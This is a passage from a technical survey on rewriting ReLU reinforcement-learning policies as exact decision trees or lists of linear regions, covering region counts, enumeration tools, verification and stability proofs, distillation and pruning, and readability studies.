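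In algorithms with separate actor and critic networks, only the actor needs a rewrite, so dormant units in the critic don't make the tree any smaller. *AltNet* (2025) reports a steady rise in inactive units in SAC agents. According to *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the problem is mainly in large critics, while actors show very little loss of plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the critic's plasticity matters more than the actor's in SAC. In DQN, a single network both estimates the values and determines the actions, so its dormant units do affect the partition.

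These results seem to conflict with the rising density that Cohan and colleagues found, including in value networks. But they used PPO with small networks and lists of sensor readings, while the clearest cases of dormancy come from DQN agents that learn from images. Cohan and colleagues also didn't measure dormancy, and the dormancy studies didn't count region borders, so it is unclear how dormancy and density develop together in one agent.

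### Visited regions and the whole partition

All of these counts come from samples of states or paths. None of the studies counts all the regions in a locomotion policy's partition, the number that determines the size of an exact tree.

Cohan and colleagues came closest to a total by counting regions in flat slices through the input space of a HalfCheetah policy with two layers of 32 units. Each slice was a square around three sampled states. A slice through states from the trained agent's path contained 1,365 regions before training and 1,467 after. For states from random actions, the number fell from 1,708 to 1,394. These counts are not far below 2,081, the maximum for one layer of 64 units with two inputs. But the full input space has 17 dimensions, so a few slices can't give the total.

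For the car task, Cohan tried to count all the regions in a window of the input space. Deeper networks had fewer regions there, but the agent visited a larger share of them. Cohan interprets this share as a measure of how "smart" a policy is, but a larger window would lower the share by including more regions without changing the car's path. The smallest regions may also be missing from the count, because Cohan identified regions by testing sample points.

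There seem to be no published counts of regions, either visited or total, for agents that learn from pixels. The Atari studies report how often units fire, which limits how varied the activation patterns can be but doesn't give their number. An image policy has thousands of inputs and often thousands of units, so results from robots with a few dozen sensors may not apply to it.

The number of visited regions is still useful as a lower limit on the number of paths in an exact tree that tests every hidden unit in turn. For the BipedalWalker policy, such a tree needs a separate path for each of the roughly 5,040 patterns that occurred in 100 episodes. It also needs paths for states outside those episodes, which Orfanos and Lelis don't count.

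## How large do exact rewrites get in practice?

Measuring the full size of an exact rewrite requires building the tree or listing every region, including those the agent never visits. Researchers have done this for networks with up to ten inputs, though often only inside a bounded box of inputs. The sizes they found range from three leaves to more than six million regions.

### Trees for two control problems

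Chang and colleagues converted policies for MountainCar and CartPole, each trained for ten million steps. MountainCar has two inputs, the car's position and velocity. CartPole has four: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The smallest MountainCar policy had one hidden unit and became a tree with three leaves. Other policies included a MountainCar network with two layers of 32 units and a CartPole network with two layers of eight. Every conversion took less than a minute.

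These trees cover every possible observation. The checks for empty branches removed a larger share of the conceivable branches for networks with more layers. The CartPole trees still grew faster than the MountainCar trees as the networks got bigger, which Chang and colleagues attribute to CartPole's larger number of inputs.

### Trees that cover only the data

Monke and colleagues keep their trees small by building only the branches that their data reach. Their algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), goes through the network layer by layer and adds nodes only for the partial activation patterns that occur in a dataset.

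They compared RENTT with EC-DT, the algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues, on three small classification datasets. One was Iris, which has four inputs, the lengths and widths of a flower's petals and sepals. They trained ten networks of each size and fitted power laws to the time and memory that the larger ones needed. In the table, $N$ is the number of hidden units:

| | RENTT | EC-DT |
|---|---|---|
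| Growth of run time | $N^{1.3}$ to $N^{1.5}$ | $N^{18.9}$ to $N^{19.0}$ |
| Growth of memory use | $N^{1.7}$ to $N^{1.9}$ | $N^{8.6}$ to $N^{8.7}$ |
| Projected time for 10,000 units | 3 to 30 minutes | about $5 \times 10^{49}$ years |
| Projected memory for 10,000 units | 31 to 630 GB | about $3 \times 10^{23}$ GB |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The computer had 96 GB of memory, which was too little to run EC-DT on larger networks.

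EC-DT's work probably grows faster than a power law. It generates all the rules before deleting any, so each extra unit should double the work. Around 27 units, this doubling looks like growth with the 19th power of $N$, but it becomes much steeper in larger networks. With 10,000 units there are $2^{10{,}000}$ conceivable patterns, a number with 3,011 digits.

RENTT's tree grows slowly because it can't have more leaves than the dataset has samples. Each sample ends up in one leaf. Iris contains 150 flowers, so its tree has at most 150 leaves, whether the network has 20 hidden units or 10,000, although extra units increase the computation at each node. In some cases, the tree reduced to a single linear formula, which Monke and colleagues take as a sign that the network was more complex than the data required.

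The comparison is between different kinds of tree, because only EC-DT's covers every input. Monke and colleagues note that RENTT could instead remove only the impossible patterns. Its tree would then be exact for new inputs too, but building it would take far more time and memory.

For an agent, the dataset would be a record of its observations. A RENTT tree built from the 100 recorded episodes of the BipedalWalker policy would have about 5,040 leaves, one for each pattern that occurred.

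### How enumerators find every region

An enumerator produces a list of regions instead of a tree. It can cut up the input space one layer at a time, as the tree algorithms do, or walk from each region to its neighbors. A walk starts at any input, whose activation pattern identifies the first region, and then repeats these steps:

1. Find out which of the region's inequalities form its sides. Many are redundant, because the other inequalities already guarantee them.
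2. Cross each side by flipping the state of the unit that switches there.
3. Use a linear program to check that the new pattern belongs to a region with some volume.
4. If the region is new, add it to the list and explore its sides in turn.

The walk ends when no region on the list has an unexplored neighbor.

This saves work because most regions have few sides. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that flat borders divide a $d$-dimensional space into regions with at most $2d$ sides on average. With eight inputs, the average is at most 16 sides, even if the layer has 256 units. An algorithm that goes through the units one by one has to check all 256 for every region.

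Crossing a side of a region normally flips one unit. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) therefore describes adjacent regions as ones whose patterns differ in a single place. The car's policy is an exception because its first two units switch along the same line, one turning on as the other turns off. Flipping only the first unit gives a pattern that occurs only on the line itself, and flipping only the second gives a pattern that no input has. A walk that flips one unit at a time would never cross the line, so it would find only two of the four regions.

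Yarbrough and colleagues say that Reachable Polyhedral Marching, a walking algorithm by Vincent and Schwager, returns incorrect results for networks in which many borders pass through one point. Their own program, Hyperlyve, simultaneously flips all the units that share a border.

Hyperlyve combines walking with cutting by layers. It walks through the regions that the first layer creates, then treats each region as a separate box and walks through the pieces that the second layer cuts it into, and so on for each later layer. For the speed-limit policy with three hidden units, the first walk would find four regions. The third unit's border cuts two of them, for a total of six. Pieces in different boxes never overlap, so many processors can work at once without sharing a list of the regions they have visited.

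Yarbrough and colleagues prove that this method finds every region in the box. But the program treats a region as empty if the largest ball that fits inside it has a radius below a small threshold, so its lists could omit very thin regions.

Listing all the regions takes at least as long as writing them down. The best known method, according to Woods and colleagues, takes time proportional to the number of regions and has to solve many linear programs. Their own algorithm avoids a complete list by starting at one observation and searching for a region where the policy could take a different action, such as braking instead of accelerating. It first tries patterns that differ from the current one in one place, then in two, and so on, and stops at the first success. This can be quick if a suitable region is close by. But in a network with 128 hidden units, 341,376 patterns differ from the current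 one in exactly three places, and in the worst case the search has to go through all $2^{128}$ patterns.

### Measured numbers of regions

Yarbrough and colleagues ran Hyperlyve on eight networks, using a 64-core processor. They counted the regions inside a bounded box for each network, but they don't report how large the boxes were. The table also gives the value of the one-layer formula, which is the maximum number of regions the whole input space could have if all the hidden units were in a single layer.

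| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions found | One-layer formula | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index (database index) | 1 | 640 | 236 | 641 | 4.6 s |
| TaxiNet (steering a taxiing aircraft) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 566,581 | 77.6 s |
| Lorenz (stability proof) | 3 | 48 | 8,222 | 18,473 | 4.8 s |
| Stanford Bunny (3D shape) | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 18,473 | 5.2 s |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | about $2 \times 10^{10}$ | 8.0 s |
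| SIS6 (stability proof) | 6 | 24 | 284 | 190,051 | 4.6 s |
| LunarLander policy | 8 | 128 | 734 | about $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ | 4.6 s |
| Rejoin policy (aerospace control) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | about $1.1 \times 10^{17}$ | 940.2 s |

The number of hidden units alone is a poor guide to the number of regions. L-Index has 13 times as many units as the Stanford Bunny network but fewer than a hundredth as many regions, because it has only one input. The effect of input count also explains why general statements about enumeration seem to contradict each other. Woods and colleagues call a full list of regions generally infeasible even for small networks, but they also cite a parallel algorithm by Yang and colleagues that can handle thousands of units. They don't give the number of inputs in either case, and a network with thousands of units may be easy to enumerate if it has one or two inputs.

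The networks with two or three inputs have between 0.4 and 1.7 times as many regions as the one-layer formula gives. The Stanford Bunny network can exceed that number because the borders of its later layers bend. The networks with more inputs have far fewer regions relative to the formula. Hyperlyve found about one region for every 500,000 that the formula allows in ACAS Xu, and one for every 18 billion in the Rejoin policy.

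Trained networks may be simpler than the formula suggests, but much of the difference probably comes from counting regions only inside boxes. With eight inputs, a box that covers a tenth of each input's range contains only a hundred-millionth of the space. Finding 734 regions in the LunarLander policy's box therefore doesn't mean that a tree with 734 leaves could replace the policy everywhere. Even inside the box, a tree would need further splits wherever the best action changes within a region.

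Hyperlyve listed the Rejoin policy's regions in under 16 minutes, at about 6,800 per second. Reachable Polyhedral Marching and another enumerator, Relucent, did not finish either that network or TaxiNet within an hour. On ACAS Xu, Hyperlyve took 8 seconds, Reachable Polyhedral Marching took 350 seconds and Relucent took 1,212 seconds. Hyperlyve had no advantage on the smallest problems, and one of the older programs was faster on L-Index, SIS6 and LunarLander.

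Storage is not yet a problem at this scale. With eight inputs, each formula has nine numbers, so the formulas for all 6.4 million Rejoin regions take about 230 MB per network output.

### Proving that a controller works

Most researchers who build rewrites this large want to prove something about a network rather than read it. Chang and colleagues wanted to show that a MountainCar policy always gets the car out of the valley. They asked whether a car starting at rest anywhere between positions −0.11 and −0.10 reaches position 0.5 within a given number of steps. For CartPole, they asked whether the pole is within 12 degrees of upright at the end of the run.

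The direct method, which Chang and colleagues call one-shot verification, describes the whole run in a single logical formula. The formula contains a copy of the policy for every step, and a solver searches for a run that fails. Each copy of the network needs an extra variable for every hidden unit and conditions linking it to the unit's weighted sum, while a copy of the tree needs no variables beyond the inputs and the action. For their example network with one hidden unit and three actions, the tree reduces the number of conditions from five to two.

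This helped, but the solver was still too slow to handle full episodes. With the one-unit MountainCar policy, it took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) on runs longer than 38 steps for the network or 64 steps for the tree. A standard MountainCar episode has 200 steps. For CartPole, the solver failed to finish within that time for any controller on runs longer than ten steps. A tree with three leaves is easy to read, but a 64-step run has $3^{64}$, or about $3 \times 10^{30}$, candidate sequences of leaves. Most of these are physically impossible, but the solver has to rule them out.

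Chang and colleagues obtained their speedups of up to 21 times on MountainCar and two times on CartPole with a second method, which divides the run into short stages. After every one or two steps, the program computes a rectangle that contains all the states the system could have reached, and the next stage starts from that rectangle. Each formula stays short, so they could analyze 200 steps of MountainCar and 25 of CartPole. But the rectangles also contain states the system can't reach, and as these accumulate, the method may fail to prove a true claim.

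The tree's advantage grew with the number of layers in the network. But Chang and colleagues ran their own solver on both the network and the tree, and left a more extensive comparison with the leading verification programs for future work. Their results therefore show that the tree helps that solver, but not that converting a policy is the fastest way to verify it.

### Proving stability region by region

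Yarbrough and colleagues did compare their method with leading verification programs on a different kind of proof, which shows that a system is stable. A stable system settles at a target state from any starting state in a given box. The usual way to prove this is to find a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing whenever the system moves. For the car, it could combine position and speed into a measure of how far the car is from being parked at the station. If this measure always falls, the car must end up parked.

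Hyperlyve trains a ReLU network to serve as the Lyapunov function and then divides that network into regions, not the controller. The function is linear inside each region, which makes both conditions easier to check:

- **Positive values.** A linear function has its lowest value at a corner of the region, so the program only has to evaluate the corners.
- **Decrease.** The function's slope is constant within the region, so the program only has to put limits on how the system itself moves.

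When a check fails, the program adds the state where it failed to the training data, trains the network further and tries again. In one two-dimensional example, an early network with eight units had 16 regions, and ten of them failed the check.

The finished functions were small. For a pendulum with two state variables, the function had 37 regions, and the whole process took 11 seconds. A robot arm with four state variables needed 3,010 regions and 53 minutes. The largest system, a model of an epidemic spreading through ten connected populations, needed only 107 regions and 77 seconds.

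Yarbrough and colleagues also tested α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the top two programs in a 2026 verification competition, on the finished functions. Neither program lists the regions first. Both failed to verify the robot arm's function within an hour, while Hyperlyve took 143 seconds. Both failed on the epidemic models with seven or more populations, which Hyperlyve verified in about three seconds each. Listing the regions was therefore worth the effort, although Vibecheck was slightly faster on one system with three state variables.

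The pendulum and the robot arm in these proofs both have neural controllers with tanh units, which have no exact rewrite. ReLU controllers do have exact rewrites, but the stability theorem as stated generally doesn't apply to them, because it assumes that the system's motion depends smoothly on its state and a ReLU controller's output has a kink at each region border. The proofs also leave out a box around the target that extends one millionth of a unit in each direction.

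Some proofs about ReLU policies don't need regions. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, studied small ReLU policies whose weights a language model had written directly. The environments had finitely many states, so a program could run the policy in every reachable state and then compute the probability of success. The computation this method needs depends on the number of reachable states, not the number of regions. The method doesn't apply directly to tasks such as MountainCar, where position and velocity vary continuously.

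### Does the size explode?

A rewrite has a very large number of regions only when the network has many inputs and many hidden units and the rewrite has to cover much of the input space. The ten-population epidemic model has more inputs than the Rejoin policy, but its Lyapunov function has only 24 hidden units and 107 regions. L-Index has more hidden units than the Rejoin policy but only one input. RENTT's trees stay small for networks of any size because they cover only the data.

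In the measurements, the number of regions does grow rapidly when units are added and the number of inputs stays fixed. The LunarLander and Rejoin policies both have eight inputs and two hidden layers, but the Rejoin policy has four times as many units and about 8,700 times as many regions. Under the one-layer formula, quadrupling the units would multiply the number of regions by about 74,000. But the two policies perform different tasks, and their boxes may differ in size, so this comparison can't establish a growth rate. Chang and colleagues' trees are better evidence on the effect of extra inputs because they cover the whole input space, but none has more than four inputs.

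For simulated robots such as HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs, the huge region counts are calculated rather than measured. The one-layer formula allows up to $7 \times 10^{20}$ regions for 128 hidden units. Listing that many at the speed Hyperlyve reached on the Rejoin policy would take more than three billion years. The true number could be much smaller, but it would have to be less than a ten-billionth of that limit for Hyperlyve to finish within a few months.

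Estimates for agents that learn from images are even more speculative. Monke and colleagues have implemented their conversion only for fully connected networks, and they expect image tasks may still be too large. The TaxiNet network in the table has only two inputs, although the original controller steers an aircraft using camera images. The two-input network comes from research that verifies image-based controllers using generative models, which produce an image from a few numbers. Its 280,217 regions divide up those few numbers, so a proof based on them covers only the images that the generator can produce.

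A tree for an image policy could limit the number of leaves by covering only recorded frames, as RENTT does. A million frames would need at most a million leaves. But a frame of 84 × 84 pixels has 7,056 inputs, so each leaf would hold 7,057 numbers for every action. If each frame had its own pattern, the leaves would take up about 28 GB per action, and the user would still need the original network for frames with new patterns.

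## Can the partition be made small enough to read?

An exact tree is often far too long for a person to read. Researchers can get something shorter by training a policy that is small or neatly structured from the start, keeping only part of an exact tree, or replacing the network with an approximation. In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable model to an opaque one. Half of those 34 use decision trees.

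### Training a small actor

The simplest way to get a small exact tree is to use very few hidden units. Orfanos and Lelis trained actors with six, which allow at most 64 activation patterns. They call their conversion method RES (ReLU Synthesizer) and compared it on eight control tasks with three earlier methods:

- VIPER distills a trained network into an ordinary tree. Orfanos and Lelis also tested a version with linear formulas in the leaves.
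- NDPS searches for the outline of a program and then adjusts its numbers until the program imitates a trained network.
- π-PRL trains a tree directly. The cost of evaluating a state during training grows exponentially with the tree's height, so its trees had only six levels. RES avoids this cost because it trains an ordinary network and builds the tree afterward.

The table gives average rewards, where higher is better:

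| Task | VIPER | VIPER, linear leaves | NDPS | π-PRL | RES, 6 units | RES, 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −5.2 | −4.2 | −5.8 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −3.7 |
| Walker2D | 771 | 4,600 | 3,672 | 5,178 | 4,797 | 5,238 |
| Hopper | 1,165 | 2,052 | 1,646 | 3,535 | 3,715 | 3,749 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,763 | 3,485 | 3,569 | 10,773 | 7,741 | 11,428 |
| Ant | 3,708 | 4,505 | 4,875 | 5,680 | 4,263 | 5,665 |
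| Swimmer | 363 | 362 | 335 | 340 | 366 | 271 |
| BipedalWalker | 193 | 301 | 273 | 274 | 297 | 301 |
| Pendulum | −186 | −225 | −147 | −145 | −137 | −142 |

With six units, RES beat π-PRL on five tasks. Orfanos and Lelis report six wins, but their table shows π-PRL ahead on Walker2D. RES clearly lost to π-PRL on HalfCheetah, where it scored 28% lower, and on Ant, where it also fell behind NDPS and VIPER with linear leaves. Each average covers only five runs for RES and three for the other methods, so the small differences may be due to chance.

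Using 32 units raised the reward by 48% on HalfCheetah and 33% on Ant, but lowered it by 26% on Swimmer. These larger trees are not exact, because Orfanos and Lelis removed the branches that the agent never used.

Even a network with six hidden units can produce a long tree. A HalfCheetah actor with all six units in one layer has 150 weights and constants. Its tree can have 64 leaves, each with six formulas of 18 numbers, which makes 6,912 numbers in the leaves alone. The tree states explicitly what happens in each region, but its leaves repeat information that the network stores only once.

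Orfanos and Lelis shorten the formulas with L1 regularization, a training penalty that pushes many weights to zero. This works best with a single hidden layer, where each test uses one unit's own weights. In later layers, each coefficient in a test combines many weights, so it disappears only if they are all zero or happen to cancel.

The shortest example for Pendulum has one hidden unit, so it has one test and two leaves. Each leaf holds a PID controller, a standard design that responds to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. With the penalty, the weights on the current error and the latest change became the same in both leaves, so only the weight on the sum of recent errors differs. The policy scored −162.6 on average, compared with −137.1 for the six-unit version. It is easy to write down, but in one leaf the weight on the sum of recent errors depends on the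 pole's position and speed, so that leaf's rule is not linear.

Training a small actor produces a new agent, so it can't explain an existing large one. The two can have quite different partitions even if they earn similar rewards, as with Cohan and colleagues' cloned networks.

### Choosing the shape of the regions

Researchers can also choose the regions before training. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues cut the input space into a grid of boxes. An extra layer replaces each observation with the limits of its box, and a network turns those limits into the coefficients of a linear formula. The policy then applies this formula to the original observation.

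All observations in a box give the network the same input, so they get the same formula. After training, a program can extract the complete policy by running the network on one observation from each box. The result is exact even if the network has tanh units.

One small example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and four boxes. The formula is roughly $a = -0.17 - 1.74x_1 - 1.82x_2$ in the box where both inputs are negative, and roughly $a = -0.30 - 1.90x_1 - 1.94x_2$ in the box where both are positive. The other two formulas lie between these, so a reader can see that the policy is almost a single linear rule.

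To find out how many boxes a task needs, Tian and colleagues started with one and added more until the policy reached a preset reward. CartPole needed 16 boxes with a linear formula in each, or 254 with a constant action in each. A drone with 12 state variables needed only one box, so ordinary linear control was enough. The grid would be a problem for a harder task with many inputs, because cutting each of HalfCheetah's 17 inputs in half makes 131,072 boxes.

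Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, instead limit the number of formulas. At each step, a selector network picks one formula from a list of 8 or 64, which alone determines the average action. By comparison, an ordinary small network used about 950 different formulas in a run of 1,000 steps. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the limited policies scored slightly lower than ordinary SAC networks (0.81 with 8 formulas and 0.85 with 64, compared with 0.87). Because the agent has to reuse its formulas, repeated cycles in its behavior become visible.

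But the selector has three layers of 1,024 units, so its borders are as hard to read as those of any other network of that size. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that their method therefore doesn't reveal which inputs matter. An input can have a coefficient of zero in the chosen formula and still affect which formula the selector picks.

A tree with simple tests solves this problem. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues train trees in which each test uses one input and each leaf holds a linear formula with a limited number of inputs. In one of their trees for LunarLander, if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the craft's rotation speed is above 0, the main engine is set to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5.

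Earlier methods trained a soft tree, which blends the outputs of all its branches, and converted it to yes-or-no tests afterward. The conversion could make the policy much worse. On LunarLander, the average reward of one such tree fell from 289 to −127 after conversion. Paleja and colleagues avoid the problem by using yes-or-no tests throughout training and adjusting them with an approximate gradient.

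Their LunarLander results show how much reward simpler leaves cost. All of these trees have eight leaves:

| Inputs used in each leaf formula | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 190 |
| 2 | 258 |
| 3 | 276 |
| All 8 | 301 |

The largest network tested earned 299 with 68,610 parameters, while the best tree has only 165 parameters. The paper also reports that a tree beat networks by 33% in a multi-lane driving task. That figure matches a comparison with the average of three networks, one of which had only 221 parameters. The tree beat the best of the three by about 3%.

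### Keeping part of an exact tree

Someone who needs to explain an existing network can build its exact tree, or as much of it as is feasible, and then shorten it. Some ways of shortening the tree preserve exactness.

The program that checks for empty branches can also account for the physical limits on each input. Suppose the vehicle in the speed-limit example stays between positions 0 and 1 and always moves forward. Then $p + v$ is always positive and $p$ never exceeds 1, so the first two tests are unnecessary. This reduces the six leaves to two, with $a = 0.5$ if $p + v \le 1$ and $a = 1.5 - p - v$ otherwise.

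The shorter tree is exact for every input inside the limits, but the agent may leave those limits if they come from recorded data instead of physics. The box defined by the limits also contains many impossible observations, such as a pendulum angle whose sine and cosine are both 1. Even inside a box, there may be too many regions to read. Yarbrough and colleagues found more than six million in one.

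**Merging leaves.** If two leaves give the same action, the test that separates them may be unnecessary. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* applies a simple version of this idea to distilled trees, replacing a test with a single leaf whenever both its branches end in leaves with the same action. This never changes the chosen action, so an exact tree would also remain exact.

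Merging leaves may not shrink the tree much. The version of the speed-limit policy that can only drive or brake has an eight-leaf tree, and only one pair of leaves meets the condition for merging. Merging that pair reduces the tree to seven leaves, but a differently arranged tree needs only three. A program would have to choose new tests to find that tree, instead of just deleting old ones.

Merging also discards the scores, so it suits only policies that always take the highest-scoring action, not those that sample their actions.

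Dropping unvisited regions shrinks the partition the most, but the result is no longer exact. Orfanos and Lelis run the policy, record which branches it uses and delete the rest. In a stricter version, they keep only a chosen number of the most common paths. Their 32-unit agents used at most about 5,040 patterns, so the pruned trees are far shorter than the full ones could be.

Deleting a branch also removes the test above it, so an observation that belonged to that branch now gets a formula meant for other observations. If the car from the first example never exceeds speed 20 during the recorded runs, the pruned tree loses the third unit's extra braking. At position 0 and speed 25, the network's acceleration is −7.5 and the pruned tree's is −5. At speed 40, they are −30 and −20. The error is zero at the border, speed 20, and grows as the car goes faster. With discrete actions, the tree could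 choose the wrong action as soon as an observation crosses the border.

Like RENTT's trees, the pruned tree still matches the network exactly on the activation patterns it kept. An engineer who keeps the original network can therefore check whether the tree includes each new observation's pattern, and ignore the tree when it doesn't. A distilled tree doesn't allow this check, because its regions don't correspond to the network's.

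Even after this step, the tree may be far too long to read. BipedalWalker has 24 inputs and four action values, so each leaf holds about 100 numbers, and 5,040 leaves hold about 504,000.

### Approximating the network

Distillation can produce a tree of any chosen size, but a tree trained once on a network's recorded decisions often performs badly. It makes a small mistake, reaches a state that the network never visited, and has no training data for what to do there.

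VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) deals with this by repeating the process. It runs the current tree, records what the network would do in the states the tree reaches, and adds those answers to the training data. It also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward. The repetition comes from an older method called DAgger. In LunarLander results from Paleja and colleagues, a 256-leaf tree trained without DAgger scored −286, while a 32-leaf tree trained with it scored 185.

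The leaves matter too. In the RES comparison, putting linear formulas in VIPER's leaves raised its Walker2D reward from 771 to 4,600.

#### Pruning a distilled tree

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, distilled from networks using a 2024 method by Kohler and colleagues. On simple tasks, the trees earned nearly as much reward as the networks (488 versus 500 in CartPole, for example), but they kept only 56% of the reward on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2D.

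The most successful pruning method in the paper counts how often the agent visits each node and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the pruned tree to check the reward. If the reward has fallen too far, the method splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it has found the nodes that the tree needs to perform well. The check is needed because a rarely visited node can still be crucial, for example if it prevents a crash.

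The CartPole tree shrank to six leaves without losing performance. On LunarLander, the reward fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 164 with 126, then rose to 206 with 32. The standard deviations ranged from about 90 to 170, so much of this variation is probably noise.

Sometimes the tree outscored the network. Another LunarLander tree earned 233, while its network earned 149. The paper suggests that the simpler tree generalized better. The higher score is useful for landing, but the tree's different behavior makes it less useful for understanding the network.

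#### Regions around chosen points

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) replaces the tree with a list of points. Each point has its own linear formula, and the policy applies the formula of the point nearest to the observation. The borders between regions are flat, as in a ReLU network, but the algorithm sets their positions.

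It starts with one point and fits one formula to the network's recorded actions. It then looks for states that are far from the point and where the critic predicts a low reward for the formula's action. Groups of such states get new points, and the process repeats. The results are averages over 20 runs:

| Task | Formulas | Reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal (moving to a target on a plane) | 3.6 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
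| MountainCar | 5.8 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| LunarLander | 55.9 | 154.8 | 161.8 |
| BipedalWalker | 116.7 | 226.0 | 313.0 |

Choosing the new points at random gave slightly better or nearly equal rewards on the first three tasks but required about two to three times as many formulas. On BipedalWalker, it required 364 formulas and gave a reward of only 195.

One MountainCar policy had only three formulas. In the middle of the valley, the force is roughly $-1.8x + 39.9v - 1.6$, where $x$ is position and $v$ is velocity. At position −0.5, this pushes a resting car left, but pushes a car already moving right at speed 0.03 further right. On the right-hand slope, the force is 1. A reader can follow how the car first backs up and then uses its momentum to climb.

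The three regions are nearly parallel stripes along the track, probably because of the units of measurement. The car's speed never exceeds 0.07 while its position ranges over 1.8, so position has much more influence on which point is nearest. Measuring speed in smaller units would change the regions. Deproost and colleagues concede that the borders may be too complex to give any insight. With more than 100 points in 24 dimensions, a reader can calculate which point is nearest but can't picture the region around it.

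#### Atari games

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) explains only the last part of the network for agents that learn from images. The earlier layers compress the game's images into 16 numbers. The method uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the features, to find states on the border between pairs of actions. It then records which action the network takes in each of these states and fits a small tree or a regression formula to the results.

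MsPacman has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, so the surrogate learns from only 36 border states. RoadRunner has 18 actions, so its surrogate learns from 153. Even with so few training states, some of the trees slightly outperformed the networks they came from.

Qian and Zhao also measured fidelity, the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. A regression model for MsPacman had a fidelity of 82.9% but played badly. A tree for RoadRunner agreed with its network only 54.7% of the time but earned more reward. Fidelity and reward have to be measured separately because some disagreements end the game while others are harmless. Fidelity matters more for explaining a network, and a tree that disagrees with its network in almost half of all states explains it poorly, however well the tree plays.

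*ReShap* (2026) includes an even shorter kind of surrogate for LunarLander, with one linear formula for each action. The surrogate takes the action whose formula gives the highest value, so each action can have only one region, which must be convex. This kind of surrogate could not represent the simple speed-limit policy, because the region for driving lies below a V-shaped line and so is not convex.

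### Size, reward and unseen inputs

Three of the methods report results for LunarLander with continuous controls. Their networks differ, so each reward is best compared with the one beside it:

| Method | Size | Reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleja and colleagues, trained as a tree | 8 leaves | 301 | 299 |
| Distillation and pruning | 32 leaves | 206 | 262 |
| Deproost and colleagues, nearest point | 56 formulas | 155 | 162 |

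The tree trained from the start is the smallest and loses no performance. The pattern holds on BipedalWalker, where an exact tree from a six-unit actor has at most 64 leaves and scored 297, while nearest-point distillation used 117 formulas and scored 226. An approximation therefore doesn't guarantee a shorter or better policy. For a readable controller on tasks like these, training one directly seems the better choice.

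An exact tree matches the network even in situations nobody has tested, and a shortened one does so within its box or for the patterns it kept. A distilled tree isn't guaranteed to match the network in untested situations. An engineer could still prove that a distilled tree is safe and use it in place of the network, but the proof wouldn't apply to the network.

### Can people read the result?

Most of these papers measure readability by counting leaves, formulas or parameters. Orfanos and Lelis assume that oblique trees are interpretable and say they did not test this. They also note that ordinary trees tend to be easier to read, because each split uses one input instead of all of them.

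*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* states that studies with human subjects have consistently found trees easier to interpret than neural policies. For this, it cites a position paper on classifiers and an essay on the concept of interpretability, neither of which is a user study of policies. The paper acknowledges that leaf count may be a poor measure of interpretability, since people may find a larger tree with clear attributes easier to read than a smaller one, and it calls for controlled user studies.

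Qian and Zhao ran a user study with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. Each participant saw four MsPacman states and a decision tree, and had to work out which action the tree would output. They recorded accuracy, response time and trust on a five-point scale, and conclude that the tree helps people understand and trust the agent.

The task is a weak test of understanding, however. One path through the tree checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, and ends at action 7. Participants can find the right answer by comparing numbers, without knowing whether feature 12 has anything to do with ghosts or pellets. Qian and Zhao list the features' lack of meaning as a limitation, along with the use of only one game and one type of model. A more demanding study would take the tree away and ask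 participants to predict the agent's action in a situation they haven't seen.

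## Does an exact rewrite show which features matter to the agent's goal?

The participants in Qian and Zhao's study could follow a tree without knowing what its features meant. Researchers who know what their agent's inputs mean are better able to interpret a rewrite, and some have used small exact rewrites to draw conclusions about what the agent had learned.

### A voltage controller with two regions

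In *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, Logemann and Veith trained an agent to keep the voltages in part of a simulated power grid close to their nominal level. The policy network receives the voltages at ten buses, the junctions where lines, loads and generators meet. Its two outputs set how much active and reactive power a solar plant at bus 5 feeds into the grid. Active power does useful work, while reactive power only flows back and forth but is commonly adjusted to control voltage.

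Logemann and Veith converted the network into an exact tree, limited to a box around the observations they had recorded. The box contained only two regions, and almost all the simulated observations fell into one of them. In that region, each output is a weighted sum of the ten voltages plus a constant:

| Bus | Weight for active power | Weight for reactive power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.006 | 0.018 |
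| 3 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.009 | −0.010 |
| 5 | −0.005 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.001 | −0.010 |
| 7 | −0.004 | −0.001 |
| 8 | −0.006 | 0.007 |
| 9 | 0.013 | −0.006 |
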